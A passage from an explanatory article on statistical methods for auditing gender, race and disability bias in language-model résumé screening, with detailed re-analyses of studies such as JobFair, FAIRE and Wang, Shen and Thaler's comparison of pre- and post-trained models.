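The difference is therefore 0.8 standard errors from zero. Its 95% interval runs from −1.5 to +3.5 points, so the gap could well be larger in teaching than in engineering.

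A regression with an interaction term tests the difference directly:

score = a + b × male + c × engineering + d × (male × engineering) + error

"Male" is 1 for the version with a man's name and 0 for the version with a woman's name, and "engineering" is 1 for engineering posts and 0 for teaching posts. The coefficient a is the average score of women in teaching, and b is the gap in teaching. The difference between women's average scores in the two occupations is c, which may only reflect better résumés. The interaction coefficient d is the amount by which the engineering gap exceeds the teaching gap, so d is the coefficient to test.

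With matched pairs, the auditor can subtract the two scores in each pair first and use a shorter equation:

gap within the pair = b + d × engineering + error

Both equations give b = 1.0 and d = 1.0 in the example. The standard error of d is 1.27, provided that the calculation for the longer equation accounts for the pairing. If several pairs share one advertisement, the calculation must account for that too.

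The regression does not solve the problem of scale. In the table of invented selection rates above, d between healthcare and engineering would be 3.9 points, although a man's name gives the same advantage in both.

Detecting a difference between gaps also takes far more data than detecting a gap. For a difference of 1.0 point to be barely significant, its standard error would have to fall from 1.27 to about 0.51, which would take around six times as many résumés in each occupation.

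With many occupations, the auditor can begin with a single test of whether all the gaps are equal. The auditor divides each gap's distance from the average gap by that gap's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. When Kline and colleagues did this for racial gaps at their 108 firms, the total was 276.5. If every firm had had the same gap, chance alone would have produced a total of about 107.

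### Many occupations at once

An audit of ten models in 25 occupations produces 250 gaps. Even if none of the models had any preference, about 12 of the gaps would be significant at the 5% level (250 × 0.05 = 12.5). Reusing the same résumés across models does not change that expected number, but it makes the false positives more likely to cluster, which can look like a pattern.

A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 250 = 0.0002. A gap would then have to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero to count as significant, so the audit would miss many real gaps. A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports.

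Kline and colleagues used this approach to identify firms that discriminated against Black applicants. On a test for discrimination in that direction only, 31 of the 108 firms were significant at the 5% level. The researchers estimated from the full set of p-values that at most 39% of the firms had no racial gap, and they could then work out how many of those firms would get a low p-value by luck. The 23 firms with the lowest values all had p-values of 0.0257 or less. The expected number of false alarms among them is:

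108 × 0.39 × 0.0257 ≈ 1.1

That is a little under 5% of 23, so the researchers could report all 23 firms and expect about one mistake. For gender, 14 firms were significant at the 5% level when tested individually, but only one, a clothing retailer that favoured women, remained significant after the same procedure.

Reporting only the largest gap creates a related problem. The occupation with the largest measured gap probably has a large true gap, but chance has probably also raised the measurement. Suppose the true gap is 1.0 point in each of 25 occupations and every standard error is 0.9. The largest of the 25 measured gaps will be about 2.8 points on average, nearly three times the true value. One remedy is to use half of the résumés to find the occupation with the largest gap and the other half to measure that gap.

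Partial pooling corrects all the estimates together by moving each one towards the overall average, with noisier estimates moving further. In its simplest form:

adjusted gap = w × measured gap + (1 − w) × average gap

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here, s is the standard error of the occupation's gap and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps across occupations. The auditor estimates τ² by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured gaps. If the measured gaps have a variance of 1.06 and each standard error is 0.9, then τ² = 1.06 − 0.81 = 0.25, and w is 0.25 ÷ 1.06 = 0.24. With an average gap of 1.0, a measured gap of 2.8 is adjusted to about 1.4. If that occupation had many more résumés and a standard error of only 0.3, its adjusted gap would be 2.3.

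The simple formula can reduce an estimate too much if a few occupations really are extreme. One car dealer in the employer experiment had a measured racial gap of 9.5 points, which the formula would reduce to about 5.5. Kline and colleagues reduced it only to 8.4, because they estimated the whole distribution of gaps and found a long tail of heavy discriminators.

The formula also assumes that the true gaps behind precise and noisy estimates are similar on average. In the 2024 report card, firms with more precise estimates tended to have smaller gaps, and simple shrinkage produced a worse ranking than the raw estimates did.

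Ranking occupations from most to least biased requires even stronger evidence. The best complete ranking of the 97 firms would have put about 27% of pairs in the wrong order, or 20% after accounting for industry. Kline and colleagues therefore preferred a few broad grades, which separate two firms only when the evidence is strong. With four grades and information on industry, they expected to misorder 5.6% of pairs.

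Even the grades depend partly on how the researchers define an industry. In an earlier version of their paper, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) used 24 industry groups and gave five firms the worst grade. In the 2024 version, they used 19 groups and gave nine firms the worst grade. They also changed details of the estimation, so the new groups may not account for the whole increase.

### When opposite gaps cancel

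Testing only the overall average avoids most of these problems, but opposite gaps can cancel out in it. Suppose an audit uses 400 engineering résumés, 400 healthcare résumés and 200 teaching résumés. The model favours men by 3 points in engineering, favours women by 3 points in healthcare and has no preference in teaching. The pooled gap, men minus women, is:

(400 × 3 − 400 × 3 + 200 × 0) ÷ 1,000 = 0

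With 600 engineering résumés and 200 healthcare résumés, the same model would have a pooled gap of 1.2 points in favour of men. The pooled gap depends on the mix of jobs in the sample as much as on the model.

Kline and colleagues found this kind of cancellation among human employers. Overall, companies contacted men and women at nearly the same rate, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms, larger than that of the racial gap. Clothing shops favoured women by 6.1 points, and wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by 3.4. Many industries had gender gaps close to zero. For race, the data were consistent with every firm either favouring White names or treating the two groups equally, so the average showed the direction correctly.

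*Automating inequality?* found a similar cancellation between occupations in language models, and an employer's overall selection rates can hide opposite gaps in separate vacancies.

Averaging the absolute sizes of the gaps keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling, but it counts noise as bias. If every true gap were zero and every standard error were 0.9 points, the measured gaps would still average about 0.7 points in absolute size. The standard deviation of the gaps, after subtracting sampling error, is a better measure.

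### JobFair: ten models in three industries

In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test whether a language model's gender gap differs between fields. They took 300 real, anonymised résumés from a job site, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, which they chose because women make up 65%, 42% and 22% of those workforces worldwide. Each résumé had three versions, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. Ten models, all from 2023 or 2024 and since replaced by newer ones, scored every version from 0 to 10.

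The researchers then ranked the three versions of each résumé from 1 (best) to 3, giving tied versions the average of their places. In the table, the first three columns of numbers give the male version's average rank minus the female version's for the complete résumés, so a positive number means the model favoured women. The last column comes from the researchers' industry regression, and a negative number means women's advantage was smaller in construction than in healthcare. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.0005, the threshold the researchers used because they ran about 100 tests.

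| Model | Healthcare | Finance | Construction | Construction minus healthcare, in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.320* | 0.390* | 0.315* | −0.224* |
| GPT-4 | 0.235* | 0.195* | 0.135 | −0.029 |
| GPT-4o | 0.420* | 0.440* | 0.495* | +0.038 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.090 | 0.155 | 0.145 | −0.030 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.335* | 0.360* | 0.130 | −0.174* |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.045 | −0.056 |
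| Llama 3 70B | 0.105 | 0.030 | 0.000 | −0.194* |
| Mistral Large | 0.240* | 0.075 | 0.115 | −0.041 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.390* | 0.315* | −0.025 | −0.335* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.165* | 0.165* | 0.050 | −0.149* |

Nearly every gap favoured women, even in construction, but the gaps in scores were modest. GPT-4o, for instance, scored the female versions of the healthcare résumés 0.38 points higher, out of 10, than the male versions.

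The number of models with a significant gap, seven in healthcare and two in construction, exaggerates the contrast between the industries. GPT-4's gap, for example, is significant in healthcare and not in construction, but the regression shows no reliable difference between the two gaps (p = 0.531).

Wang and colleagues concluded that bias against men was strongest in healthcare. The regression supports this for five of the ten models when healthcare is compared with construction, but only for Llama 3 70B when it is compared with finance. Three models, including GPT-4o, had their largest gap in finance in the regression.

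The regression also appears to include shortened copies of the résumés, which the researchers made for another test. For GPT-3.5, the gaps on complete résumés are nearly identical in healthcare (0.320) and construction (0.315), but the difference between the two industries in the regression is 0.224. Several coefficients are too finely graded to be averages over 100 résumés per industry, but they are consistent with averages over 400, or 100 résumés at four lengths each. If the researchers treated the four lengths of one résumé as independent observations, the regression's p-values are too small.

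With only three industries, the study also cannot show that the share of women caused the differences, because healthcare, finance and construction differ in many other ways, including the length and quality of their résumés. Some models also had little room to raise their scores. Mistral Large already gave the versions without a gender line an average of about 8.6 out of 10.

The shortened résumés were part of Wang and colleagues' attempt to classify bias by its cause. They first separated level bias, where one group gets worse results on average, from spread bias, where one group's results are more uncertain even if the averages are equal. They found no significant spread bias in any model, although the ranks ran only from 1 to 3, which limits how much the spread can differ between groups.

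They then divide level bias into two kinds, using a distinction from economics. An employer with a taste-based bias prefers one group. An employer with a statistical bias uses group membership to guess at something the application leaves out, such as education or productivity. More information should therefore shrink a statistical bias and leave a taste-based bias unchanged.

To separate the two, the researchers kept random passages amounting to about 10%, 40% or 60% of each résumé and checked whether the gender gap changed with the number of words. It changed significantly for two models. Halving a résumé's length increased women's advantage by about 0.05 ranks with Claude 3 Sonnet, while shorter résumés reduced women's advantage with Llama 3 8B. The researchers classified the level biases of the other eight models as taste-based.

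That conclusion rests on the lack of a significant change, which doesn't prove that nothing changed. It also depends on the strict threshold of 0.0005. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had p-values of 0.0012 and 0.0036, which would have been significant under a Bonferroni correction for just the ten models in this test. Shortening a résumé also removes qualifications and probably lowers its score, which can change the gap even if the model never uses gender to fill in missing information.

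## A worked case: engineering, healthcare and teaching in the FAIRE benchmark

FAIRE, a benchmark that Wen and colleagues released in April 2025, covers ten job categories, including engineering, healthcare and teaching. Its appendix lists the average score for every category, model and group, so readers can compute the gaps between groups and use them to check the researchers' conclusions.

The five models date from 2024: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Newer models have replaced them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025 and 3.5 Haiku in February 2026. OpenAI will stop serving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to developers on January 14, 2027. FAIRE's results are therefore a poor guide to current hiring software, but its detailed tables make it useful for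 learning how to read an audit.

### How the benchmark works

The résumés came from a public collection of more than 2,400. Wen and colleagues call them authentic, but Baselight's *Resume Dataset* describes them as examples scraped from the résumé site LiveCareer. The researchers used ten of the collection's 24 categories, with ten job descriptions in each.

Wen and colleagues tested two kinds of edit separately. One changed the applicant's name, and the other changed the applicant's experience, for example by adding a racial group to a line about supporting students. The names came from the City of New York's *Popular Baby Names* (2018), a list compiled from birth registrations, though Wen and colleagues describe it as New York census data. The list ranks names by how common they are in each ethnic group, so a high-ranking name is not necessarily distinctive of that group. GPT-4o, one of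 the models under test, wrote the descriptions of racial experiences.

For direct scoring, the model rated each résumé from 1 to 5 on five criteria: relevance to the role, significance of the experience, relevance of the skills, achievements, and cultural fit. For ranking, the model was told that each résumé had a different race label and was asked for an ordered list of races. The ranking therefore tests how a model responds to an explicit label, while the scoring test with names depends on what the model infers from them.

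### GPT-4o's gender gaps

The table below gives GPT-4o's average score for the female versions minus its average for the male versions. Positive numbers favour women.

| Job category | Names | Experience edits |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Healthcare | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Teaching | +0.04 | −0.08 |

Taken at face value, the results show that GPT-4o favours women in engineering and men in healthcare, the reverse of the usual stereotypes. In teaching, the direction depends on how the résumé signals gender. Women's names give a slight advantage, but experience edits associated with women give a disadvantage.

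How much these numbers mean depends on how many ratings went into each average, and the averages themselves give some evidence of that count. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) shows that, for a given number of whole-number ratings, the average can take only certain values. If ten people each answer one question, the possible averages are 0.1 apart. If they each answer five, the possible averages are 1 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.02 apart. Brown and Heathers checked 71 psychology articles this way and found at least one impossible average in about half of them.

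Every healthcare and teaching average in FAIRE's appendix is a multiple of 0.02. This suggests 50 ratings per average, which would fit ten résumés with five ratings each. Most of the engineering averages fit steps of 0.025, which suggests 40 ratings from eight résumés.

If the inference is right, a gap of 0.08 in healthcare or teaching is a total of four points over 50 ratings. The gaps of 0.04 for teachers' names and 0.05 for engineers' names are two points each. The ratings are also not independent, because the model gives all five ratings of a résumé in one response. If it took one point off four of the five ratings for a single résumé, that would produce a gap of 0.08.

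The other professions show the same mixture of small gaps. With names, GPT-4o scored women higher in five of the ten categories and men higher in three, with two ties. The average gap was +0.01 and the standard deviation of the ten gaps was 0.064. Chance alone could produce that much variation if a fifth of the ratings changed by one point between the male and female versions, in random directions:

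√(0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.063

This calculation shows that slight inconsistency in the model could by itself produce differences of this size between occupations. It does not prove that the gaps are noise, because the actual share of ratings that changed is unknown.

### What the significance tests compare

Wen and colleagues report paired t-tests, but these may not settle whether such gaps are real. Each test compares one group's edited résumés with the originals for one model, using the ten professions as its ten observations. Recomputing the results from the appendix confirms this.

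GPT-4o's scores for the Asian experience edits are an example. Across the ten professions, they are 0.369 points higher than the scores for the original résumés on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.140. The t-value is:

t = 0.369 ÷ (0.140 ÷ √10) = 8.31

With ten observations, a t-value above 2.26 or below −2.26 is significant at the 5% level, so this result is strong evidence that the edit raised scores fairly consistently across professions.

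The test does not show whether professions differ, because it treats variation between them as noise, and opposite shifts in different professions would cancel out in the average. A researcher would need the scores of individual résumés to find out whether the gap in engineering differs from the gap in teaching.

The tests also use the original résumé as the baseline, so they do not compare the groups with one another.

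### Errors that the tests reveal

Recomputing the t-values also checks the printed averages. For the women's experience edits, GPT-4o's printed averages give t = 0.478, as reported. For the men's, they give t = +0.57, but Wen and colleagues report −2.496, so those averages are not the ones used in the test.

The likely cause is a copying error. In the first six professions, from human resources to agriculture and including healthcare and teaching, the men's averages are identical to those in the table for names. The reported t-value is negative, so men's real scores in these professions were probably lower on average than the printed ones, which would move the gaps towards women. The apparent change of direction in teaching and the −0.08 for healthcare under experience edits are therefore unreliable. Engineering is not among the six. The men's averages for names contain a smaller discrepancy,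 giving t = 2.85 instead of the reported 2.63.

A larger problem is that all 20 averages for men and women in GPT-4o-mini's table for gendered names match GPT-4o's digit for digit, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The scores probably belong to GPT-4o, because GPT-4o-mini's scores for original résumés and for racial names are higher.

The reported t-values for GPT-4o-mini, −7.04 for men and −7.53 for women, follow exactly from the duplicated numbers, so the mix-up happened before the researchers ran the tests. The researchers appear to have compared GPT-4o's scores for edited résumés with GPT-4o-mini's scores for the originals. With racial names, GPT-4o-mini's average scores never differed from those for the originals by more than 0.11 points, but the duplicated numbers make it look as if gendered names lowered scores by up to 0.30. The duplicated numbers cannot support the researchers'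 conclusion that GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to both genders, although the table for experience edits, which has different numbers, also shows lower scores.

Three of the four appendix tables use the wrong baseline for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where its scores for the original résumés are identical to Claude 3.5 Haiku's. The fourth table, for racial names, has different scores, presumably Sonnet's own. Wen and colleagues report that all five racial groups scored significantly lower than the originals under experience edits. Against the scores that seem to be Sonnet's own, none of the five differences is significant, and the average drop for Asian applicants shrinks from 0.105 to 0.039.

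Sonnet's scores for gendered names are also suspicious. All 20 are within 0.06 points of Haiku's scores for the gender experience edits, and nine are identical.

### Summaries that conflict with the appendix

One of the paper's summary tables lists the largest racial deviation from the original score for each model in five professions. For GPT-4o-mini in teaching, the table gives +0.08 for White applicants, but the appendix gives −0.08. The sign matters because Wen and colleagues describe a slight preference for White teachers. In the appendix, the White version of the teaching résumés scores lowest, at 4.40, while the Hispanic version scores 4.56.

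Only eight of the 25 entries in that summary match the largest deviation in the appendix, and five of those eight are for GPT-4o. For Llama in information technology, for example, the summary lists a penalty of 0.25 points for Asian applicants, while the appendix lists 0.04.

The ranking results can also be checked with arithmetic. When a model ranks one man and one woman, one gets rank 1 and the other rank 2, so the average ranks for men and women must add up to 3. They do for four of the models, but GPT-4o's averages, 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women, add up to 2.65.

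At least one of the averages must be wrong. If the women's average is right, the men's should be 1.85, and GPT-4o put the woman first in 85% of pairs. If the men's average is right, the women's should be 1.50, and GPT-4o put the woman first in half of them, showing no preference.

For race, the five average ranks should add up to 15, and in the tables they do, apart from rounding. The accompanying text does not always match the tables. Wen and colleagues write that Haiku's ranks fell between about 2.9 and 3.1, which would mean nearly equal treatment, but their table gives 2.4 for White applicants and 3.6 for Native American applicants, a wider range than Llama's.

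All five models ranked Native American applicants last on average. This may reflect résumé quality rather than bias, because the résumés in each batch came from different people and the Native American label may have tended to go to weaker ones. When GPT-4o instead scored résumés directly, with names included, its average for Native American applicants was 4.24, the highest of the five groups.

### Llama 3.3 70B and the original résumé

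Llama 3.3 70B has some of the largest numbers in the benchmark. The engineering averages below show why a large difference from the original is hard to interpret.

| Version of the engineering résumés | Names | Experience edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| White | 4.60 | 3.80 |
| Hispanic | 4.55 | 3.95 |
| Asian | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Black | 3.85 | 3.83 |
| Native American | 3.85 | 4.58 |

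Under experience edits, scores fall from the original by 0.77 points for Asian and Black applicants and by 0.80 for White applicants. The groups differ by at most 0.03 points, or about one point in 40 ratings, so almost all of the drop is common to all three rather than a penalty specific to Asian or Black applicants.

The Native American version, however, loses only 0.02 points and ends up 0.78 points above the White one. With names, White and Hispanic applicants keep nearly the full original score, while the other three groups lose about 0.75 points. The averages fall into two clusters, one near 4.6 and one between 3.80 and 3.95. Sales and finance have a similar split.

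The two clusters are more likely to come from separate runs with some difference in the set-up, such as another version of the job descriptions, than from a racial preference. The preference would have to be a strange one, with Llama penalising a Native American name heavily and a Native American experience hardly at all, while doing the opposite for White applicants.

Scores for the original résumés show a sign of such differences. Llama's average for the original sales résumés is 4.66 in the table for gender experience edits and 4.28 in the other three tables. These résumés contain no added group signal, so the difference of 0.38 must have another cause. If the low engineering scores come from a different run, they should be compared with an original score from that run, but the paper does not provide a separate one.

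In their audit of names, Gao and colleagues found no reliable racial gap with Llama 3.3 70B. They used yes-or-no decisions and different jobs, so their result does not directly contradict FAIRE's scores. Still, a model that really took 0.75 points off for a Black name in FAIRE would probably show some racial preference in the audit too.

### Which conclusions survive

Comparing the groups with one another avoids the problems with the original scores. The table below lists the groups with the highest and lowest average results over the ten professions. With five groups, the highest and lowest will differ somewhat even if a model is unbiased.

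| Model | Names: highest / lowest | Difference | Experience edits: highest / lowest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Native American / Asian | 0.07 | Asian / Native American | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Native American / White | 0.02 | Hispanic / Asian | 0.06 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hispanic / Black | 0.05 | Black / Native American | 0.03 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Asian and Black / White | 0.02 | White / Asian | 0.07 |
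| Llama 3.3 70B | Hispanic / Asian | 0.36 | Native American / White | 0.39 |

Wen and colleagues' clearest finding is that GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants, and it survives for experience edits. The Asian version had the highest average of the five groups in all ten professions. Its lead over the White version averaged 0.31 points, and a paired test of those two groups gives t = 8.6. The finding does not extend to names, where Asian applicants had the lowest average. The three occupations show the same contrast:

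| GPT-4o, Asian minus White | Names | Experience edits |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Healthcare | −0.12 | +0.30 |
| Teaching | +0.04 | +0.28 |

GPT-4o was therefore responding to something in the added experience, not to any sign that an applicant was Asian. The edits may have differed in more than the name of the group, and the scoring instructions may also have contributed. Wen and colleagues report that the advantage over the original was largest for cultural fit, at 0.80 points. For that score, the model had to rate how well the candidate's "background and personal traits" suited the company culture, which could prompt it to consider group membership.

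The claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet penalised Asian applicants is not well supported. It depends on Haiku's baseline, and under experience edits Sonnet's average was slightly higher for Asian applicants (4.30) than for White applicants (4.29). The claim that Llama was biased against Asian and Black applicants in particular is no better supported. Llama's lowest average under experience edits was for White applicants, and its results for names depend on the unexplained clusters.

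This problem is not visible in the paper's summary for Llama, which puts Native American applicants 0.26 points below the original. In the appendix, their average is 0.01 points above it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Sonnet each give similar scores to different racial groups, and the differences among the three models are too small to support Wen and colleagues' claim that Haiku is the most balanced. In the ranking test, Haiku clearly ranked White applicants highest on average, although the different résumés in each batch could explain this.

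The evidence supports a modest advantage for women under experience edits. Averaged over the ten professions, women scored higher than men by 0.18 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.12 with Llama, 0.09 with Sonnet and 0.05 with Haiku. GPT-4o's result is unusable because of the copied scores. When only the names changed, the gaps for GPT-4o, Haiku and Llama were about 0.02 or smaller. Gao and colleagues' much larger test of names found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B both favoured women, as they did in FAIRE's experience results.

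The evidence for any difference between engineering, healthcare and teaching is weaker. GPT-4o's preference for the Asian experience edits was nearly the same size in all three. The largest gender contrast was in GPT-4o-mini's scores under experience edits, where women scored 0.22 points higher than men in engineering but 0.06 points lower in teaching. Based on the inferred sample sizes, those gaps total nine points over 40 ratings in engineering and three points over 50 in teaching. Without the individual scores, there is no way to tell whether the contrast came from the occupation or from one or two of the eight engineering résumés.

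## Studies in which one group is favoured in nearly every occupation

FAIRE appears to have used only eight to ten résumés per profession, too few to show whether a model treats engineers and teachers differently. Other studies compared dozens of occupations, and several found that models favoured the same group in nearly all of them. These results suggest that a model has a general preference, most often for women, and that the occupation changes only its strength. JobFair's results fit this pattern, since nearly every gap in its three industries favoured women. If the pattern holds, an audit of one occupation can show which group a model favours in the others, but not by how much.

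### Rozado: 22 models and 70 professions

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. Language models wrote ten résumés and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions. Rozado showed each model a job description and two résumés for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Rozado then asked again with the names swapped.

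In Rozado's study, each résumé appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so a model that ignored names would pick men and women equally often. Instead, the 22 models picked the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 valid decisions, and each model significantly favoured women. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between men and women, the gap disappeared, so the models must have been reacting to the names.

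The models chose women more often than men in all 70 professions, and the lead was significant in all but carpenter after a correction for multiple tests. However, Rozado's test treats women's 56.9% and men's 43.1% as results from two separate samples, although every choice of a woman is also a rejection of a man. For the full data set, Rozado reports a lead of 34 standard errors, while a simple comparison of 56.9% with 50% gives about 24. Both leads are too large to be due to chance, but each profession has only about 440 decisions, so some of the weaker leads might not be significant under a stricter test.

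Women's lead was larger in professions that employ more women. The correlation between the share of women in a profession and the share of women picked was 0.48, so a profession's gender mix accounts for about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in the share of women picked. In these results, job stereotypes seem to change the size of the preference for women without reversing it.

The gap nearly vanished when the models rated each résumé separately from 1 to 10. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives averages of 8.65 for women and 8.61 for men, a standardised difference of 0.09. Rozado reports that no individual model had a significant gap in this test. This is hard to reconcile with the combined t-value of 16.14, which implies an average of about 3.4 per model (16.14 ÷ √22), a value that would normally be significant.

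A candidate's position in the prompt mattered more than gender. The models picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, but men and women appeared first equally often, so this does not explain why the models picked women more often.

### Wang, Shen and Thaler: 29 models and 177 occupations

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covered 177 occupations that account for nearly half of American employment. Twenty of its 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been through post-training. The other nine were pre-trained versions of open models from Meta, Alibaba and the research institute Ai2.

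For each occupation, the researchers generated 100 candidate profiles from American labour-market data, with numerical values for education, work experience, grades and skills. They turned each profile into eight résumés, one for every combination of male or female, Black or White, and disabled or not disabled. A block of text near the top of each résumé stated all three characteristics. Each model then chose one candidate from each of 400 pairs per occupation, or 70,800 pairs in total.

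The two candidates in a pair always came from different profiles, so they usually differed in qualifications as well as demographics. The researchers used a regression to separate the two:

ln(odds of picking candidate 1) = g × gender + r × race + d × disability + q × qualifications + p × position

Each variable is candidate 1's value minus candidate 2's. Gender, for example, is 1 if only candidate 1 is a woman, −1 if only candidate 2 is a woman, and 0 if both have the same gender. The qualifications term stands for five separate terms, for education, experience, grades, technology skills and general skills.

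Suppose two men are alike except that candidate 1 has one more year of work experience. The coefficient for a year of experience is 0.522, which gives candidate 1 a 62.8% chance of being picked. If candidate 2 is a woman, subtracting the gender coefficient of 0.119 lowers the total to 0.403 and candidate 1's chance to 60.0%. Men and women have the same qualifications on average because every profile exists in all eight versions. The regression adjusts for any differences left by the random pairing.

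The table gives the results for the 20 post-trained models. The last two columns convert each coefficient into the amount of education or work experience that would have the same effect.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Chance against an equally qualified rival without it | Same effect in education | Same effect in work experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.119 | 53.0% | 12 months more | 2.7 months more |
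| Black | +0.079 | 52.0% | 8 months more | 1.8 months more |
| Disabled | −0.066 | 48.3% | 7 months less | 1.5 months less |

Wang, Shen and Thaler describe the first result as women being selected 13% more often than men (53.0% to 47.0%). They compare this advantage to a year of education. The models gave a year of work experience over four times as much weight as a year of education, so the advantage is worth less than three months of experience.

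All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The disability effect varied in direction between models but was a penalty on average. Two statistical methods with more flexible assumptions gave the same direction for all three effects. They estimated the gender effect at 0.076 and 0.138, so its size is less certain than its direction.

### How the effects vary across the 177 occupations

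The researchers tested whether the effects changed with an occupation's hourly wage, total employment and share of workers from the group concerned. Women's advantage grew with wages. In an occupation with a middling share of women, the fitted advantage rose from about 8% at wages two standard deviations below average to about 18% at two above. Women's advantage also appeared to grow with the share of women in the occupation, as in Rozado's results, but this trend was not statistically significant. Black candidates' advantage may also have grown with wages (p = 0.051).

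The disability penalty was larger in occupations where disabled people make up a larger share of workers. At average wages and employment, the fitted penalty is about 4% in the occupations with the smallest share and about 9% in those with the largest. The evidence for this trend (p = 0.020) may be weaker than it seems. The government publishes disability rates only for broader groups of occupations, so many of the 177 occupations share the same rate, but the calculation treats them as independent.

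These figures are fitted trends, so they do not show that women were ahead in each of the 177 occupations. A straight line would smooth over a single exception. The standard error of the gender effect is 0.0065, which implies that the separate estimates would vary across occupations with a standard deviation of roughly 0.09 (0.0065 × √177). With an average of 0.119, perhaps one estimate in twelve would favour men, and chance could account for many of those.

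### Before and after post-training

Ten of the post-trained models had a pre-trained counterpart, which allowed Wang, Shen and Thaler to estimate what post-training changed.

| Coefficient | Before post-training | After post-training | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.026 | +0.126 | 396% |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | 413% |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | 352% |
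| One more year of work experience | +0.094 | +0.399 | 326% |

After post-training, a candidate's gender shifts the odds about five times as much as before, so in one sense post-training clearly amplifies the role of demographics, as the researchers conclude. But the weights on education and experience also grew four- to fivefold. The pre-trained models chose almost at random, which made every coefficient small, and post-training made their choices much more systematic.

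Post-training changed the demographic effects far less when they are measured against work experience. Being female helped a candidate as much as about 3.3 months of extra experience before post-training and 3.8 months after it. The disability penalty fell from 4.4 months to 2.6. Post-training therefore increased the penalty to a disabled candidate's odds while reducing the extra experience needed to offset it.

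Post-training also seems to explain why the direction is so uniform. In the pre-trained models, women had almost no advantage in the occupations with the fewest women and an advantage of about 5% in those with the most. Post-training added roughly 10% or more to women's advantage across the whole range. The stereotyped pattern remained, but it became small next to a general preference for women.

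To find out why disability fared differently, the researchers examined the post-training data of Ai2's Olmo 3, the only model in the study with fully public training data. Among 110,295 safety examples, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This gap is a plausible explanation, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and the researchers did not test this explanation by retraining a model on more balanced data.

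The disability penalty was about 7% for candidates with work experience and 11% for those without any. Models may be using disability to guess at abilities that the résumé leaves out, as JobFair suggests some models may do with gender.

### The comparison with human employers

Wang, Shen and Thaler also compared the post-trained models with a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence experiments on human employers. The model figures below are averages of the models' separate estimates, so they differ slightly from those above.

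| Applicants | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more positive responses | 13% more selections |
| Black applicants, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled applicants, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The two columns differ sharply on race, but they record different kinds of choices. An employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to pick exactly one, so the same preference can produce very different ratios.

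The human benchmark also varies between studies. Kline and colleagues' experiment with large American companies implies that Black applicants receive only about 9% fewer contacts than white applicants. The models favour Black applicants by about the same amount, whereas their preference is small compared with the larger human gaps found in other studies.

### Earlier evidence on race

Two studies from 2024 found a preference for White names across most occupations. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to 554 real résumés, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and counted which groups' résumés were among the 10% most similar to each description.

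Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. The 8.6% cannot be a share of 27 tests, because two tests would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%. The racial percentages may therefore come from a larger set of tests. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%. White men's names had the advantage over Black men's in all 27.

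The exceptions did not follow the make-up of the workforce. Of the three models, only GritLM favoured women in any of the gender tests. It did so for engineers, marketing and sales managers, and other sales workers, although only 15% of the engineers in that category are women. Wilson and Caliskan concluded that the models treat White and male as a default and have no separate preference for each occupation. According to a summary for Brookings, an American think tank, such models could create disparities in occupations that do not have them now.

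However, the racial result depended on how Wilson and Caliskan chose the names. In the main test, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When the researchers used equally common names, Black names were favoured in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding largely to how common a name was.

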